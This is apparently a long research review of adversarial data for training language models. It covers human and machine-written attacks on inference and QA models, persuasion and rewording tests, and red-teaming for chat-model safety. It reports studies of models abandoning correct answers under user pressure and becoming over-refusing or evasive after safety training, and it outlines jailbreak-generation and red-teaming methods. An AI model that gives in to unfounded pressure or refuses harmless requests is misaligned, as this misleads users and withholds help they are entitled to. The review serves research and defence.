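It is also unclear what a perfect score on ANLI would mean. Madaan and colleagues read 40 of the largest Llama model's errors on MNLI and found some ambiguity in every one, so the remaining mistakes on that dataset are largely cases where people could disagree. They did not do the same for ANLI. Nie and colleagues had a linguist review 500 ANLI examples from each round, and the linguist flagged only 3% to 4% as ambiguous or doubtful, far too few to account for the 30% or more that the largest Llama model still got wrong.

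## Machine-written examples modelled on human ones

People who try to fool a model are inventive but slow. Since 2021, researchers have tried to build on the attacks people wrote by training a language model on them and having it write similar ones. It is easy to produce many examples this way, but harder to make them resemble what people will try next.

### Generating questions

Bartolo, Thrush and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Question Answering Model Robustness with Synthetic Adversarial Data Generation*, built an early pipeline of this kind around the human questions from *Beat the AI*. It worked as follows:

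1. The pipeline took a passage of text.
2. One model marked short stretches of the passage that could serve as answers.
3. Another model, trained on questions that people had written to fool earlier systems, wrote a question for each answer.
4. Existing question-answering models then answered the question. Depending on how far they agreed, the pipeline kept the question, replaced its answer with theirs, or threw it out.
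5. The researchers trained a new model on both the generated and the human-written questions.

The fourth step replaces the human validators and involves a trade-off. A question that existing models all answer correctly is probably valid but may not teach a new model much, while one they get wrong may be either hard or nonsensical. Some questions make sense but don't match the answer the pipeline picked, and replacing that answer makes them usable.

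Training on the generated questions raised F1 on the *Beat the AI* tests by 3.7 points overall, and scores rose on nine of the twelve datasets that Kaushik and colleagues had used. The researchers also asked people to attack the finished models, and they fooled the model trained with generated questions 8.8% of the time and a model trained without them 17.6% of the time. This is better evidence than the test scores, because each model faced new attacks aimed at it.

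Adding 1.5 million more generated questions raised the rate at which the model was fooled to 12.3%. A model trained only on generated questions also scored lower than one trained on human-written questions.

### Suggesting questions to annotators

A generator working alone can only produce what it has learned to produce, so *Models in the Loop*, by several of the same researchers, kept human annotators in charge and gave them a "generative annotation assistant". The annotator marked an answer in a Wikipedia passage, and the assistant suggested a question, which the annotator could accept, edit or reject. In some versions, the assistant also suggested the answer.

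The model to fool was an ELECTRA trained on questions from the 2021 pipeline. It led Dynabench's leaderboard at the time, so few attacks succeeded. The researchers tried twenty set-ups, collected 2,000 validated questions with each, and trained a new ELECTRA on each set of questions. The table shows five of the set-ups. The assistant in these rows was trained on the *Beat the AI* questions. The last two columns give the new model's F1 scores.

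| Set-up | Seconds per question | Validated model error rate | Seconds per confirmed failure | Aimed at RoBERTa | Twelve other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No target model, no assistant | 57.2 | 0.63% | 11,537 | 21.1 | 52.0 |
| Target model, no assistant | 61.5 | 1.86% | 4,863 | 26.9 | 58.8 |
| Suggested questions, likeliest first | 54.2 | 3.09% | 2,458 | 29.8 | 56.8 |
| Suggested questions and answers, likeliest first | 38.5 | 5.63% | 988 | 30.7 | 55.9 |
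| Suggested questions and answers, those the target got wrong first | 44.2 | 9.46% | 668 | 30.3 | 55.2 |

When people were trying to fool the target, suggested questions alone slowed them down in six of nine set-ups, presumably because a strange suggestion takes time to read and repair. All six set-ups that also suggested answers were faster than working unaided. The highest error rate, 9.53%, came from an assistant trained on both SQuAD and *Beat the AI*, but annotators using it needed 56.3 seconds per question, which was slower than the fastest set-up.

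The best assisted data improved scores on the hardest *Beat the AI* questions. On the twelve other datasets and on questions aimed at BiDAF, however, all fifteen assisted set-ups with a target model did worse than the unassisted one. The assistants seem to have led people to write the kinds of question the assistants were trained on, which helped on similar tests but lowered scores slightly elsewhere. The set-ups that fooled the target model most often did not produce the best training data.

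In the first two rows, adversarial questions written without help beat ordinary ones by 6.8 points on the twelve datasets, whereas Kaushik and colleagues found that ordinary questions did better. But three people checked every question in this study, and annotators could submit questions that failed to fool the model. About 98% of the questions failed to do so. The set therefore resembles Kaushik and colleagues' random selection more than their set of successful attacks, which accounted for most of the loss in performance. It was also very small, and the paper notes that adversarial data helps most when there is little of it.

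### Imitating human attackers

Sinha, Balashankar and colleagues (2023), in *Break it, Imitate it, Fix it*, asked whether imitating one round of human attacks could prepare a model for later rounds. They trained BERT on ordinary inference data, the 16,900 examples from ANLI's first round, and machine-written examples based on that round, then tested it on all three rounds. T5, which is about as good at the task as BERT, wrote the added examples, so the gains could not come from a stronger model's knowledge.

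The generator had two versions. The simpler one, direct imitation, was trained to reproduce the hypothesis a worker had written for a given passage and label. The other added a small classifier that evaluated the text as T5 generated it and steered each next token towards the intended label. This guided version mostly recombined phrases from human attacks. For example, it combined a hypothesis about the population of Nassau County with one about the Crystal Mountain Resort to produce "Crystal Mountain population increased from 2010 to 2016."

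For comparison, Sinha and colleagues tried TextFooler and BERT-Attack, two programs that replace words in existing examples with near-synonyms. They also had their own generators imitate ordinary inference examples instead of attacks. The table gives accuracy in percent. Guessing would score about 33%.

| Added to BERT's training | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 44.1 | 32.5 | 29.4 |
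| Word replacement (TextFooler) | 24.1 | 27.9 | 30.3 |
| Word replacement (BERT-Attack) | 35.1 | 29.0 | 31.3 |
| Direct imitation of ordinary examples | 22.9 | 28.1 | 29.4 |
| Guided imitation of ordinary examples | 33.9 | 33.7 | 33.5 |
| Direct imitation of human attacks | 48.2 | 39.1 | 40.2 |
| Guided imitation of human attacks | 50.1 | 43.4 | 39.9 |

The paper's headline results are for the best generator in each round. Scores rose from 44.1% to 50.1% on the attacks the generators had imitated, and from 32.5% to 43.4% and 29.4% to 40.2% on the two later rounds. The same generators helped much less when they imitated ordinary examples. The guided version gained 1.2 and 4.1 points on the later rounds but lost about ten on the first, and the direct version gained nothing on any round. Most of the benefit therefore came from the human attacks.

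The gains look large next to those from collecting more human data. Nie and colleagues trained BERT on the second-round attacks. Guided imitation used none of those attacks, but it came within two points of BERT's score on the second round and beat it by more than six points on the third. The comparison is rough because two teams ran the experiments separately and the guided generator's results varied a good deal between runs.

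As with RoBERTa, some of the improvement may come from learning how ANLI's workers phrase things. A generator that recombines workers' phrases would reproduce those habits in its training examples. A hypothesis-only test of the retrained BERT would show how much this matters.

The hate-speech results are weaker. Sinha and colleagues measured them by AUC, the probability that the classifier scores a random hateful message higher than a random harmless one (0.5 is chance). Imitating the second round's attacks raised AUC on that round from 0.76 to 0.84 when the imitation was direct and to 0.83 when it was guided. On the fourth round, direct imitation lowered AUC from 0.77 to 0.76, while guided imitation raised it to 0.79, a gain about the size of the uncertainty between runs.

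### Why word replacement backfired

Word replacement cut accuracy sharply on ANLI's first round and by a few points on the second. It did not lower accuracy on the third, where BERT already scored below chance, and it barely changed the hate-speech scores. Sinha and colleagues' statement that such attacks "degrade robustness" therefore rests on two rounds of one dataset.

The usual measures of an attack's quality do not explain the damage done by TextFooler, and Sinha and colleagues leave the reason open. They checked 100 examples from each of three methods by hand and found that the labels were correct for 51% of TextFooler's examples, 78% of the guided imitations and 39% of the direct imitations, which still helped. TextFooler's correctly labelled attacks were also hard, fooling BERT 98% of the time even after it had trained on the first round. By an automatic measure of similarity, TextFooler's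 attacks were closer to the second round's text than the direct imitations were.

A worker wrote that the band Big Data "did not produce any albums in 2007", and TextFooler changed this to "Massive Data did not engender any albums in 2007." This tests whether a model can handle a strange word and a garbled name, whereas the workers' attacks mostly depended on numbers, implications and facts that the passage left out. TextFooler also made 50 variants of each original, so BERT's data included many sentences that no worker would write, and many of these had the wrong label. Direct imitation produced even more labelling errors, but its hypotheses, like the workers', were new statements about the passage.

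A third comparison method, CT-GAN, failed differently, mostly copying phrases from the passage even when it was supposed to write a contradiction. Sinha and colleagues point out that this could teach a model that a statement taken straight from the passage does not follow from it.

The hate-speech data somewhat supports this explanation. Human annotators made about half of it by changing a few words of an existing message, and word replacement did help slightly on this data within the same round, raising the score from 0.76 to 0.78.

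### What each kind of example costs

In *Models in the Loop*, an annotator took about 81 minutes to produce one confirmed failure without help, and about 11 minutes with the best assistant. A generator doesn't need an annotator for each example, but one run of Sinha and colleagues' guided version took about 100 GPU hours, including training.

Neither figure includes the human attacks that the generators needed as examples to imitate. Sinha and colleagues tested how many were needed by training the direct version on smaller samples. With about 1,000 attacks, its examples raised accuracy to 36.5% and 36.1% on the later rounds, but with 100, accuracy was below the baseline on all three rounds. The BERT in this test had already trained on all 16,900 human attacks, so the test shows how few attacks the generator needs but doesn't show that a team could buy only 1,000 in total.

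More than a fifth of the guided generator's sampled examples had the wrong label, and paying people to find them would also use up part of the saving. Unlike the 2021 team, Sinha and colleagues did not pay anyone to attack the retrained models, so the later rounds only show how the models handle old attacks. They don't show how people would adapt to the retrained models. Accuracy on SNLI and MNLI also fell.

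### Many examples and realistic ones

These experiments used small models, but current safety pipelines still rely on similar steps. *Rapid Response* (2024) starts from a few observed jailbreaks, uses a language model to generate similar ones, and trains a filter on the results. The filter blocked many more attacks, including some of kinds it had not seen, while refusing modestly more harmless requests. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) starts instead from rules that people write to define harm. A model with no safety training writes requests covering each category in the rules, along with harmful and harmless replies, and further processing adds variety.

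Direct comparisons of human-written and machine-written attacks as training data for large language models are hard to find. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) provides indirect evidence. It trained Llama 2-chat 7B on attacks written by another model, and Llama's safety score rose by 1.5%, even though its original training had included human-written harmful conversations. The machine-written attacks evidently helped, but the experiment had no comparison group trained on an equal number of new human-written attacks.

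The closest comparison between people and models is of the attacks they write. In *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models*, Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues (2026) trained a small classifier to distinguish true accounts of people's experiences from invented ones. People and Llama 3.3 then rewrote accounts to change the classifier's label while keeping the meaning. Both had up to ten tries and saw the label and the classifier's confidence after each.

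| Task | People succeeded | Llama 3.3 succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Make an invented account look true | 52.7% | 90.6% |
| Make a true account look invented | 52.2% | 4.2% |

Llama needed fewer attempts than people did, and its rewrites kept closer to the original meaning. Pfründer and colleagues discarded the quarter of the human rewrites that drifted furthest from it. But an analysis of the wording suggests that Llama made generic changes that signal truth, while people made targeted use of cues to deception. Collecting Llama's successful attacks as training data would produce thousands of invented accounts that pass as true and almost no true accounts that pass as invented, and a larger collection would have the same imbalance. Llama had instructions and feedback but no human rewrites to learn from, so a generator trained the way Sinha and colleagues trained theirs might do better. Pfründer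 and colleagues did not test that, or train the classifier on either set of attacks.

Fluent writing can also be unrealistic. *ToxiGAN* (2026), which proposes a different way of generating toxic text, compares several methods on a hateful message full of slang and broken grammar. Rewriting the message with a language model, or translating it into another language and back, tended to produce tidy sentences that lost some of the original meaning. This is only one illustrative example, but the loss of realism matters because a filter has to catch the messages people actually post.

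Tests that resemble the generated data can hide the problem. *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) re-examined a prompt-injection detector tuned on examples written by GPT-4. The detector's average AUC was 0.97 on a dataset of single messages but 0.57, little better than chance, on one where an agent uses tools to carry out tasks. Since nobody tuned the same detector on human-written attacks, the drop may be due more to the change of setting than to who wrote the examples.

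Comparison with human writing is also getting harder. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) warns that crowd workers can now use a language model to produce fluent text for almost any task without disclosing it. A team that pays extra for human-written attacks therefore has to check that people wrote them.

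## Keeping answers stable under rewording, irrelevant detail and persuasion

A model can answer a question correctly and then get it wrong when someone rewords it, adds an irrelevant sentence or replies "I don't think that's right". These failures can occur without a malicious user, and they are easy to collect because the tester already knows the right answer and only has to vary the input. Training on them has worked well for irrelevant detail in mathematics. Results for persuasion vary greatly between models, and the training can teach a model to dismiss valid corrections.

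### Counting the answers that survive

The test uses two versions of an input. The second version changes the wording or the surrounding text, or adds an objection, but the meaning of the question and its correct answer stay the same. The tester counts how many of the model's correct answers survive the change:

survival rate = K / C

C is the number of questions the model answers correctly at first, and K is the number of those it still answers correctly afterwards.

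Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right, and a user then objects to every answer without giving a reason. The model keeps 60 of its right answers and abandons 20. It also changes 12 of its 20 wrong answers to right ones. The survival rate is 60/80, or 75%, but overall accuracy falls only from 80% to 72%, because the 12 corrections offset more than half of the 20 losses. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) calls a change from right to wrong under pressure "regressive" and a change from wrong to right "progressive".

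Accuracy can rise even when a model abandons correct answers. *CausalT5k* (2026), which tests reasoning about cause and effect, reports that GPT-3.5 abandoned 20.7% of its right answers under pressure, yet its accuracy rose from 61.8% to 87.2% because it also corrected all its wrong ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also corrected all its wrong answers, but it had only about ten. It abandoned three-quarters of its right answers, so its accuracy fell from 96.7% to 27.3%.

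Some answers would have changed even without the user's objection. To account for this, Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, replayed each conversation twice, once with the objection and once with that line deleted, and counted only the difference. This correction matters more for some models than others. On harder arithmetic problems, Anthropic's Haiku 4.5 changed its answer up to 26% of the time with no objection. If 8 of the 80 right answers in the example would have changed if the question were just repeated, the objection accounts for only 12 of the 20 losses.

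### Talking models out of correct answers

*Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites an early experiment in which models changed 46% of their answers when asked only "are you sure?", on average across ten models and seven tasks. Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, tested more elaborate persuasion on six models. They used 1,236 yes-or-no questions about general facts, medical research and whether a message was hateful, keeping only questions that GPT-4o answered with at least 95% confidence. GPT-4o also wrote the misleading messages, which relied on repetition, logic, credibility or emotion.

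Huang and colleagues then combined these appeals with six further tactics. The persuader could claim to belong to the model's own group or to supervise it, and could write politely or cite statistics. The other two tactics used the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) to tell the model that it had low self-esteem or was prone to confirmation bias. After each of up to four persuasive turns, the researchers asked the original question again separately and read the answer from the probabilities of "yes" and "no", so a polite "you may have a point" did not count as a change of answer.

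With the four basic appeals alone, average robustness ranged from 71.7% for GPT-4o-mini to 3.5% for Llama 3.2 3B. Larger models were not always more robust. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 scored 49.3%, while the 72-billion version scored 32.5%. The extra tactics had no consistent effect. Telling GPT-4o-mini that it had low self-esteem lowered its robustness by 19 points on average, but when the persuader claimed authority, Mistral 7B's score on factual questions rose from 8.9% to 27.4%.

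To build training data, Huang and colleagues collected 9,497 cases in which a model started with the right answer but changed it within four turns. They took 500 cases for each model, 400 for training and 100 for testing, and fine-tuned the model to identify the persuasive tactic and keep its answer. For comparison, they used a system prompt to tell the original model to keep correct answers despite persuasive arguments. The table shows robustness in percent, averaged over the datasets and tactics.

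| Model | No defence | Warning in the prompt | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 60.1 | 95.0 | 98.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 35.7 | 72.1 | 79.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 33.1 | 59.5 | 63.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 39.2 | 41.8 | 41.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13.1 | 39.2 | 13.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 9.1 | 24.5 | 11.5 |

The scores without a defence are above zero, even though every case had fooled a model, because a case that fails under one tactic often passes under another.

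The warning alone gave most of the benefit and takes almost no effort to add. Fine-tuning beat it for three models, by 3.6 to 7.2 points on a small test set, and made almost no difference for the two Llama models. But when the researchers asked the models to state their confidence along with each answer, the warning did better than fine-tuning for four of the six. The differences between models are hard to interpret because GPT-4o-mini was trained through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, while the other five used QLoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights.

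The robustness score also slightly overstates robustness, because Huang and colleagues divide by all the questions and so count answers that were wrong from the start as robust. This makes little difference for most of the models. But the fine-tuned Mistral, when it also had to state its confidence, got only 79.1% of the questions right at the start. Its reported robustness of 51.2% means that about 38% of those correct answers stayed correct.

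These models are old by the standards of late 2026, but Huang and Zhang's experiment on eleven newer ones suggests that a single persuasion score would mislead for them too. The experiment measured changes of verdict, not correctness, on a set of moral judgements. A user's fairly confident opposing opinion moved GPT-5-mini by 38.1 percentage points and Haiku 4.5 by 13.1, while a mild challenge that stated no opinion moved them by 4.7 and 21.7 points respectively. Anthropic's Opus 5 barely moved under either. Across ten models, the rankings under the two kinds of objection were almost uncorrelated, so failures collected with one kind may be poor training data for the other.

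### Rewording the question

When researchers reword a question, someone has to check that it still means the same thing. This check serves the same purpose as validation in human-written datasets. Persuasion tests don't need it because they don't change the question.

Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio (2026), in *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks*, gave models a passage and a question about it. They kept the passage fixed and searched for rewordings of the question that produced answers unfaithful to the passage, which they call intrinsic hallucinations. A rewording counted only if a judge model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, found that it and the original question implied each other.

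Two people checked 150 of the judge's decisions. Their agreement with the judge on whether an answer was unfaithful was 0.80 and 0.86, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect agreement). Agreement on whether two questions meant the same was lower, at 0.68 and 0.64, so some of the successful attacks probably changed the question's meaning slightly. One attacking model also had instructions to try introducing ambiguity, which is hard to reconcile with the rule that the meaning must not change.

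The strongest method for closed models had a language model propose rewordings and kept those that produced the worst answers. Sharma and colleagues ran it on 100 examples from each of three datasets. One of these, FaithEval, uses passages that deliberately contradict common knowledge, so a model has to follow the text over its own memory. On FaithEval, only 30% of GPT-5-mini's faithful answers stayed faithful after rewording, and the figure was no higher than 53% for any of the five closed models. On the other two datasets, it was about 75% for GPT-5-mini. Rewording seems to do the most damage when the model already has an answer in memory that conflicts with the text.

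These figures describe the worst rewording a search could find, so they are weak evidence of how often an ordinary user's phrasing would cause a failure. In about 23% of the successful attacks on closed models, the model hedged, refused or claimed that it lacked the information, rather than inventing an answer. The share was higher for most attacks on open models, partly because several of these searches looked for wording that made "Unable to answer" a likely reply. Swapping individual words worked badly, as it had with TextFooler on inference data, and usually produced awkward questions and few failures. Having a language model rewrite the questions made them more natural and caused more failures.

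*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (Maloyan, 2026), a doctoral thesis mostly about hostile inputs, includes a small experiment with harmless edits. Maloyan made five variants of each of 20 prompts by inserting a word, reordering words or changing punctuation. GPT-4o-mini produced exactly the same text for only 5% of the variants.

This result is weak evidence that answers are unstable. The experiment relied only on keeping each edit very small to ensure that the prompts stayed equivalent, but a small edit can reverse a question, for instance by inserting "not". It also compared replies exactly, so two correct replies in different words counted as a change. Its 120 calls to the model covered each original prompt once and its five variants, so it didn't measure how much the reply varies when the prompt stays the same.

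Neither author team trained a model on the failures it found. Sharma and colleagues leave adversarial training to future work, and Maloyan reviews the idea of training on lightly altered copies of examples but does not test it on these prompts. It is therefore still unclear whether collected rewordings would make good training data for current models.

### Irrelevant detail in mathematics

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, did train on altered inputs, and they avoided the problem of checking equivalence by generating the problems from scratch. Their program works as follows:

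1. It builds a network of quantities, such as the number of shops on each of several campuses, in which some quantities depend on others.
2. It picks a target quantity and works out the chain of calculations that leads to it.
3. It adds further quantities that the chain never uses.
4. It turns everything into sentences and shuffles the irrelevant ones among the relevant ones.

The added quantities cannot change the answer because nothing in the chain depends on them. The program also has every correct step, so it can check a model's working as well as its answer.

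Irrelevant sentences made all six models that Yang and colleagues tested perform worse. On five-step problems, raising the number of irrelevant statements from one to fifteen reduced the share of solutions with every step correct from 43% to 19% for Grok-3-Beta and from 26% to 2% for GPT-4.1. The accuracy of final answers fell less than that of the steps.

The researchers then trained Llama 3.2 1B on 30,000 problems of up to 15 steps, varying how much irrelevant material the problems contained. The table gives the percentage of solutions with every step correct. "Longer" problems have 16 to 22 steps.

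| Irrelevant detail in training | With distractors, up to 15 steps | With distractors, longer | Without distractors, up to 15 steps | Without distractors, longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.9 | 13.2 | 82.0 | 17.1 |
| Light | 64.8 | 6.9 | 67.3 | 7.1 |
| Medium | 65.8 | 7.2 | 69.4 | 10.0 |
| Heavy | 78.0 | 18.6 | 82.3 | 19.9 |
| Mixed | 73.2 | 15.3 | 78.1 | 15.6 |

Training with many distractors more than doubled accuracy on distracting problems of familiar length, without lowering accuracy on clean ones. Training with only a few lowered accuracy on clean problems by 15 points and roughly halved it on longer ones. The model trained with many distractors still solved only 18.6% of longer problems that contained distractors. Having it explore several possible next steps, with a second model scoring each partial solution, raised this to 24.2%.

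Jia and Liang's retrained model had apparently learned to skip the last sentence of a paragraph. Shuffling makes that shortcut useless, which may be part of why this training worked. But the experiment used one very small model and sentences built from templates, so a model could still learn the style of these problems without learning to ignore irrelevant detail in ordinary writing. Yang and colleagues also used generic distractors, controlling their number but not selecting those that had fooled the model, so the result supports training on hard inputs more than it supports collecting failures.

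*Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON* (2026) applies a similar idea to instructions. It inserts up to three competing instructions and three irrelevant pieces of data into a training example but keeps the target output the same, so training penalizes a model that just follows the last instruction.

### Resisting pressure without resisting correction

In Huang and colleagues' persuasion experiments, the persuader was always wrong. A model that never changed its answer would have scored 100%, so the fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini's near-perfect result could mean either that it recognises bad arguments or that it resists all arguments. The study has no test to distinguish the two.

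Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, had already shown how serious the problem can be. They had two small models debate trivia questions and generated several possible replies at each turn. A reply scored well if it gave the right answer or led to right answers later in the debate. They then used pairs of better and worse replies as training data, some rewarding a model for keeping a correct answer and others for giving up a wrong one. The test set was split evenly between the two kinds of case. The figures are percentages of cases handled correctly.

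| Training | 8B model keeps a right answer | 8B model accepts a correction | 70B model keeps a right answer | 70B model accepts a correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.1 | 59.2 | 54.5 | 61.5 |
| Resistance only | 54.7 | 19.4 | 50.7 | 13.7 |
| Both kinds | 61.7 | 60.2 | 80.4 | 68.7 |

Both models are versions of Llama 3.1. Training only on resisting persuasion doubled the smaller model's ability to keep a right answer but cut its acceptance of corrections by two-thirds. The larger model got worse at both, partly because in some training runs it learned to refuse to answer. Balanced training improved both abilities in both models.

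Stengel-Eskin and colleagues then examined what made the balanced 8B model change its answer. They could predict its choice about 96% of the time from the probabilities it gave to its current answer and to the proposed one. The model had learned to switch when the proposed answer was more plausible by its own estimate. This works well for trivia the model has partly learned. It would presumably work less well when the correct answer is surprising, or newer than the model's training data, and the user has good evidence for it.

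Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, compared how models respond to pressure and to evidence. When a model answered correctly, a user suggested a wrong answer and asked whether it was sure. When it answered incorrectly, it received a reference note supporting the right answer. Before any extra training, Llama 3.1 8B abandoned 70.5% of its right answers under pressure without evidence and corrected 60.7% of its wrong ones when given the note. It corrected 53.9% when the same note appeared as the user's own opinion.

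Ma and colleagues built training data from each model's own responses and trained four small open models to withstand pressure. On a fact-checking dataset, this reduced Llama 3.1's yielding by 32.9 points but also reduced its use of evidence by about 50 points. For three of the four models, the training reduced yielding on all four datasets but damaged the use of evidence on three of the datasets. The fourth model, Qwen3 8B, was the most resistant before training, and the training made it yield more often on every dataset. Such data may therefore do little good, and some harm, when a model already handles pressure well.

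Training models both to resist pressure and to update on evidence helped but did not remove the conflict between the two. Llama 3.1 improved at both on three of the four datasets, and Qwen3 on only one. This is less encouraging than Stengel-Eskin and colleagues' result, though their main test used the same kind of trivia debate as their training data. Ma and colleagues also found that many of the same internal components drive yielding to pressure and updating on evidence, which would make it hard to change one without the other.

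Their test has a gap because it applies pressure and evidence to different questions. *Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same questions for both. Its benchmark presents each question in six versions. The first five present the question alone, with a user asserting a right or wrong answer, or with a passage supporting the model's answer or a different one. In the sixth, the passage supports one answer while the user insists on another, and both differ from the answer the model gave on its own. The reply shows whether the model followed the evidence, gave in to the user or kept its original answer. In this version, Qwen3.5-9B followed the passage 44.0% of the time and the user 22.5%.

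The method from He and colleagues needs no training. It has the model quote which parts of the input are pressure and which are evidence, then gives the pressure less weight and the evidence more while the model answers. With this method, Qwen3.5-9B followed the passage 58.2% of the time and the user 5.5%. Completely removing the influence of the user's claim lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 92.9% when the user was right.

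In a two-turn conversation with the newer Qwen3.8-27B, a prompt again produced much of the gain. A system prompt explaining the difference between evidence and unsupported claims raised the share of replies that followed the passage over the user from 31.2% to 61.3%, while the attention method reached 75.3%. A developer who trains on failures of this kind should therefore compare the trained model with the untrained one, both with and without a good prompt, and test whether the trained model accepts valid corrections. Even this benchmark covers only part of that second test, because the passages that contradict the model are false by design. It rewards a model for trusting a document over a user, but a model that trusts every document will also accept wrong ones.

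## Safety training for chat models

Training models only to resist bad arguments made some of them reject good ones too, and safety training for chat models has a similar problem. When developers collect harmful requests that a model wrongly answered and train it to refuse them, the model also starts refusing harmless requests that look similar. Researchers call this over-refusal, and the main remedy is to add such harmless requests to the training data. The problem had already appeared in 2019 in a system that only had to recognise offensive messages.

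### Attacking an offensive-language classifier

In *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019) first trained a BERT classifier on comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, about a tenth of which were offensive. Crowd workers then tried to write messages that they considered offensive but the classifier marked as safe. For the workers, "offensive" meant out of place in a friendly conversation with someone they had just met online.

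Workers could score up to five points, with two tries at each, and the points had no cash value. After collecting 1,000 messages that fooled the classifier, the team retrained it and had workers attack the new version. From the second round on, a message had to fool both the newest classifier and the original. Workers averaged 4.56 points in the first round, 2.56 in the second and 1.6 in the third.

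For comparison, workers also wrote 3,000 offensive messages without trying to fool a classifier. Dinan and colleagues added nine harmless messages for every offensive one, taken from an existing collection of small talk. They trained one classifier on the ordinary set and another on the adversarial set, and both also trained on the Wikipedia comments. The table gives F1 for the offensive class. F1 is 2PR / (P + R), where precision P is the share of flagged messages that are offensive and recall R is the share of offensive messages that the classifier flags.

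| Test messages | Original classifier | With ordinary messages | With adversarial messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia comments | 83.3 | 82.1 | 78.0 |
| Ordinary messages | 68.1 | 88.0 | 83.7 |
| Adversarial, round 1 | 0.0 | 68.6 | 78.2 |
| Adversarial, round 2 | 0.0 | 31.8 | 62.1 |
| Adversarial, round 3 | 0.0 | 13.7 | 59.9 |

The original classifier scores zero on the adversarial rows because a message entered the set only if that classifier missed it. Training on messages from the same three rounds helps the scores in the last column. Each round's test set has only 100 offensive messages.

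The classifier that the team retrained after the first round better shows how well training on attacks carries over to new ones. It scored 32.1 on the third round's messages, which workers wrote to fool a later version, while the classifier trained on all three batches of ordinary messages scored 13.7. Training on the first 1,000 attacks therefore helped it detect attacks from two rounds later, though it still missed 78 of the 100.

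The adversarial messages were offensive in less obvious ways than the ordinary ones. Words from a list of common English obscenities appeared in 18.2% of the ordinary messages, 2.6% of the first adversarial round and 1.2% of the third. In a blind comparison of 100 ordinary messages with 100 from the first adversarial round, annotators found figurative language in 11% of the ordinary messages and 19% of the adversarial ones, and negation in 12% and 23% respectively. Workers had evidently noticed that the classifier reacted to rude words, so they wrote insults without them.

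Workers could also fool the classifier by using context. In a further round, they saw part of a conversation and had to continue it with an offensive reply. When one speaker mentioned loving to read, a worker replied that reading the menu doesn't count, which is an insult only in response to that remark. Average scores rose back to 2.89 points. After training on 2,400 such replies, a version of BERT given the whole conversation had an F1 of 66.4, compared with 59.0 for one given only the reply.

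The adversarial training also lowered the classifier's precision. On the Wikipedia comments, precision fell from 85.3% to 71.4%, while recall rose from 81.5% to 86.1%. For every 1,000 offensive comments in the test, the retrained classifier caught about 45 more than the original and wrongly flagged about 205 more harmless ones. The classifier trained on ordinary messages lost only three points of precision. Workers had searched only for offensive messages that the classifier missed, not for harmless ones that it wrongly flagged, and small talk about hobbies contains few sentences that could pass for an insult.

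### Turning a bad reply into training data

The correct label is obvious when a classifier misses an insult, but a tester who finds a harmful reply from a chat model doesn't have a good reply to put in its place.

One solution is to train a classifier on the model's own replies. *LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022) did this for a family of Google chat models with up to 137 billion parameters. Crowd workers held 8,000 conversations with the model, totalling 48,000 turns. In some they chatted naturally, in others they raised sensitive topics, and in the rest they tried to make the model violate a written set of safety objectives. Three other workers rated each reply. A reply counted as safe only if at least two of them cleared it on every objective.

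Thoppilan and colleagues then trained LaMDA to predict these ratings for its own candidate replies. Before answering a user, the system drops candidates with low predicted safety ratings and ranks the rest by quality. The team also used predicted safety and quality ratings to select 800,000 of 2.5 million turns from the pretraining conversations, then trained the model to write similar replies. Neither step required anyone to correct the bad replies in the collected conversations.

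Ranking replies by quality gives some protection against evasive ones. A program that answers every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "Ok" scores 70% for making sense, so LaMDA's ranking also favors replies that are specific and interesting.

Larger LaMDA models were hardly any safer than smaller ones without safety training, but considerably safer with it. However, the test used adversarial conversations from the same collection as the training data. Thoppilan and colleagues say that most participants found common problems and missed rarer ones, so the result is weak evidence of how LaMDA handles unusual attacks.

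In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) collected comparisons between replies. Anthropic recruited 324 US crowd workers and asked them to make an AI assistant behave badly, paying most of them $7.50 to $9.50 for every five conversations. At each turn the assistant gave two replies, and the worker picked the more harmful one. Showing two replies doubled the chances of catching a failure, and each choice produced a preference pair, which is two replies to the same conversation with one marked as worse. The workers made 38,961 attacks, including 17,739 on the 52-billion-parameter model that supplied the training pairs.

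A separate preference model learns from the pairs to give any reply a score. If b is its score for the better reply and w its score for the worse one, the usual training loss is:

loss = log(1 + e^(w − b))

The loss is 1.31 when the worse reply scores 2 and the better one scores 1, and 0.31 when the scores are swapped. Training reduces the loss, so it pushes the scores into the order that the workers chose. This method doesn't require a definition of "harmful", and Ganguli and colleagues left that judgement to the workers.

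"Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms" (Ganguli et al., 2022) uses a preference model's harmlessness scores in two ways. In rejection sampling, the assistant writes 16 replies, and the crowdworker trying to provoke harmful output sees only the two that the preference model rates least harmful. In reinforcement learning, the score is the reward used to train the assistant. Rejection sampling takes more computation each time someone uses the model, while reinforcement learning takes more during training.

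Rejection sampling made the assistant hardest to attack, but Anthropic noticed that the assistant tended to resist attacks by being evasive. A model can be harmless simply by refusing to help, so Anthropic also trained its preference model on comparisons of helpfulness.

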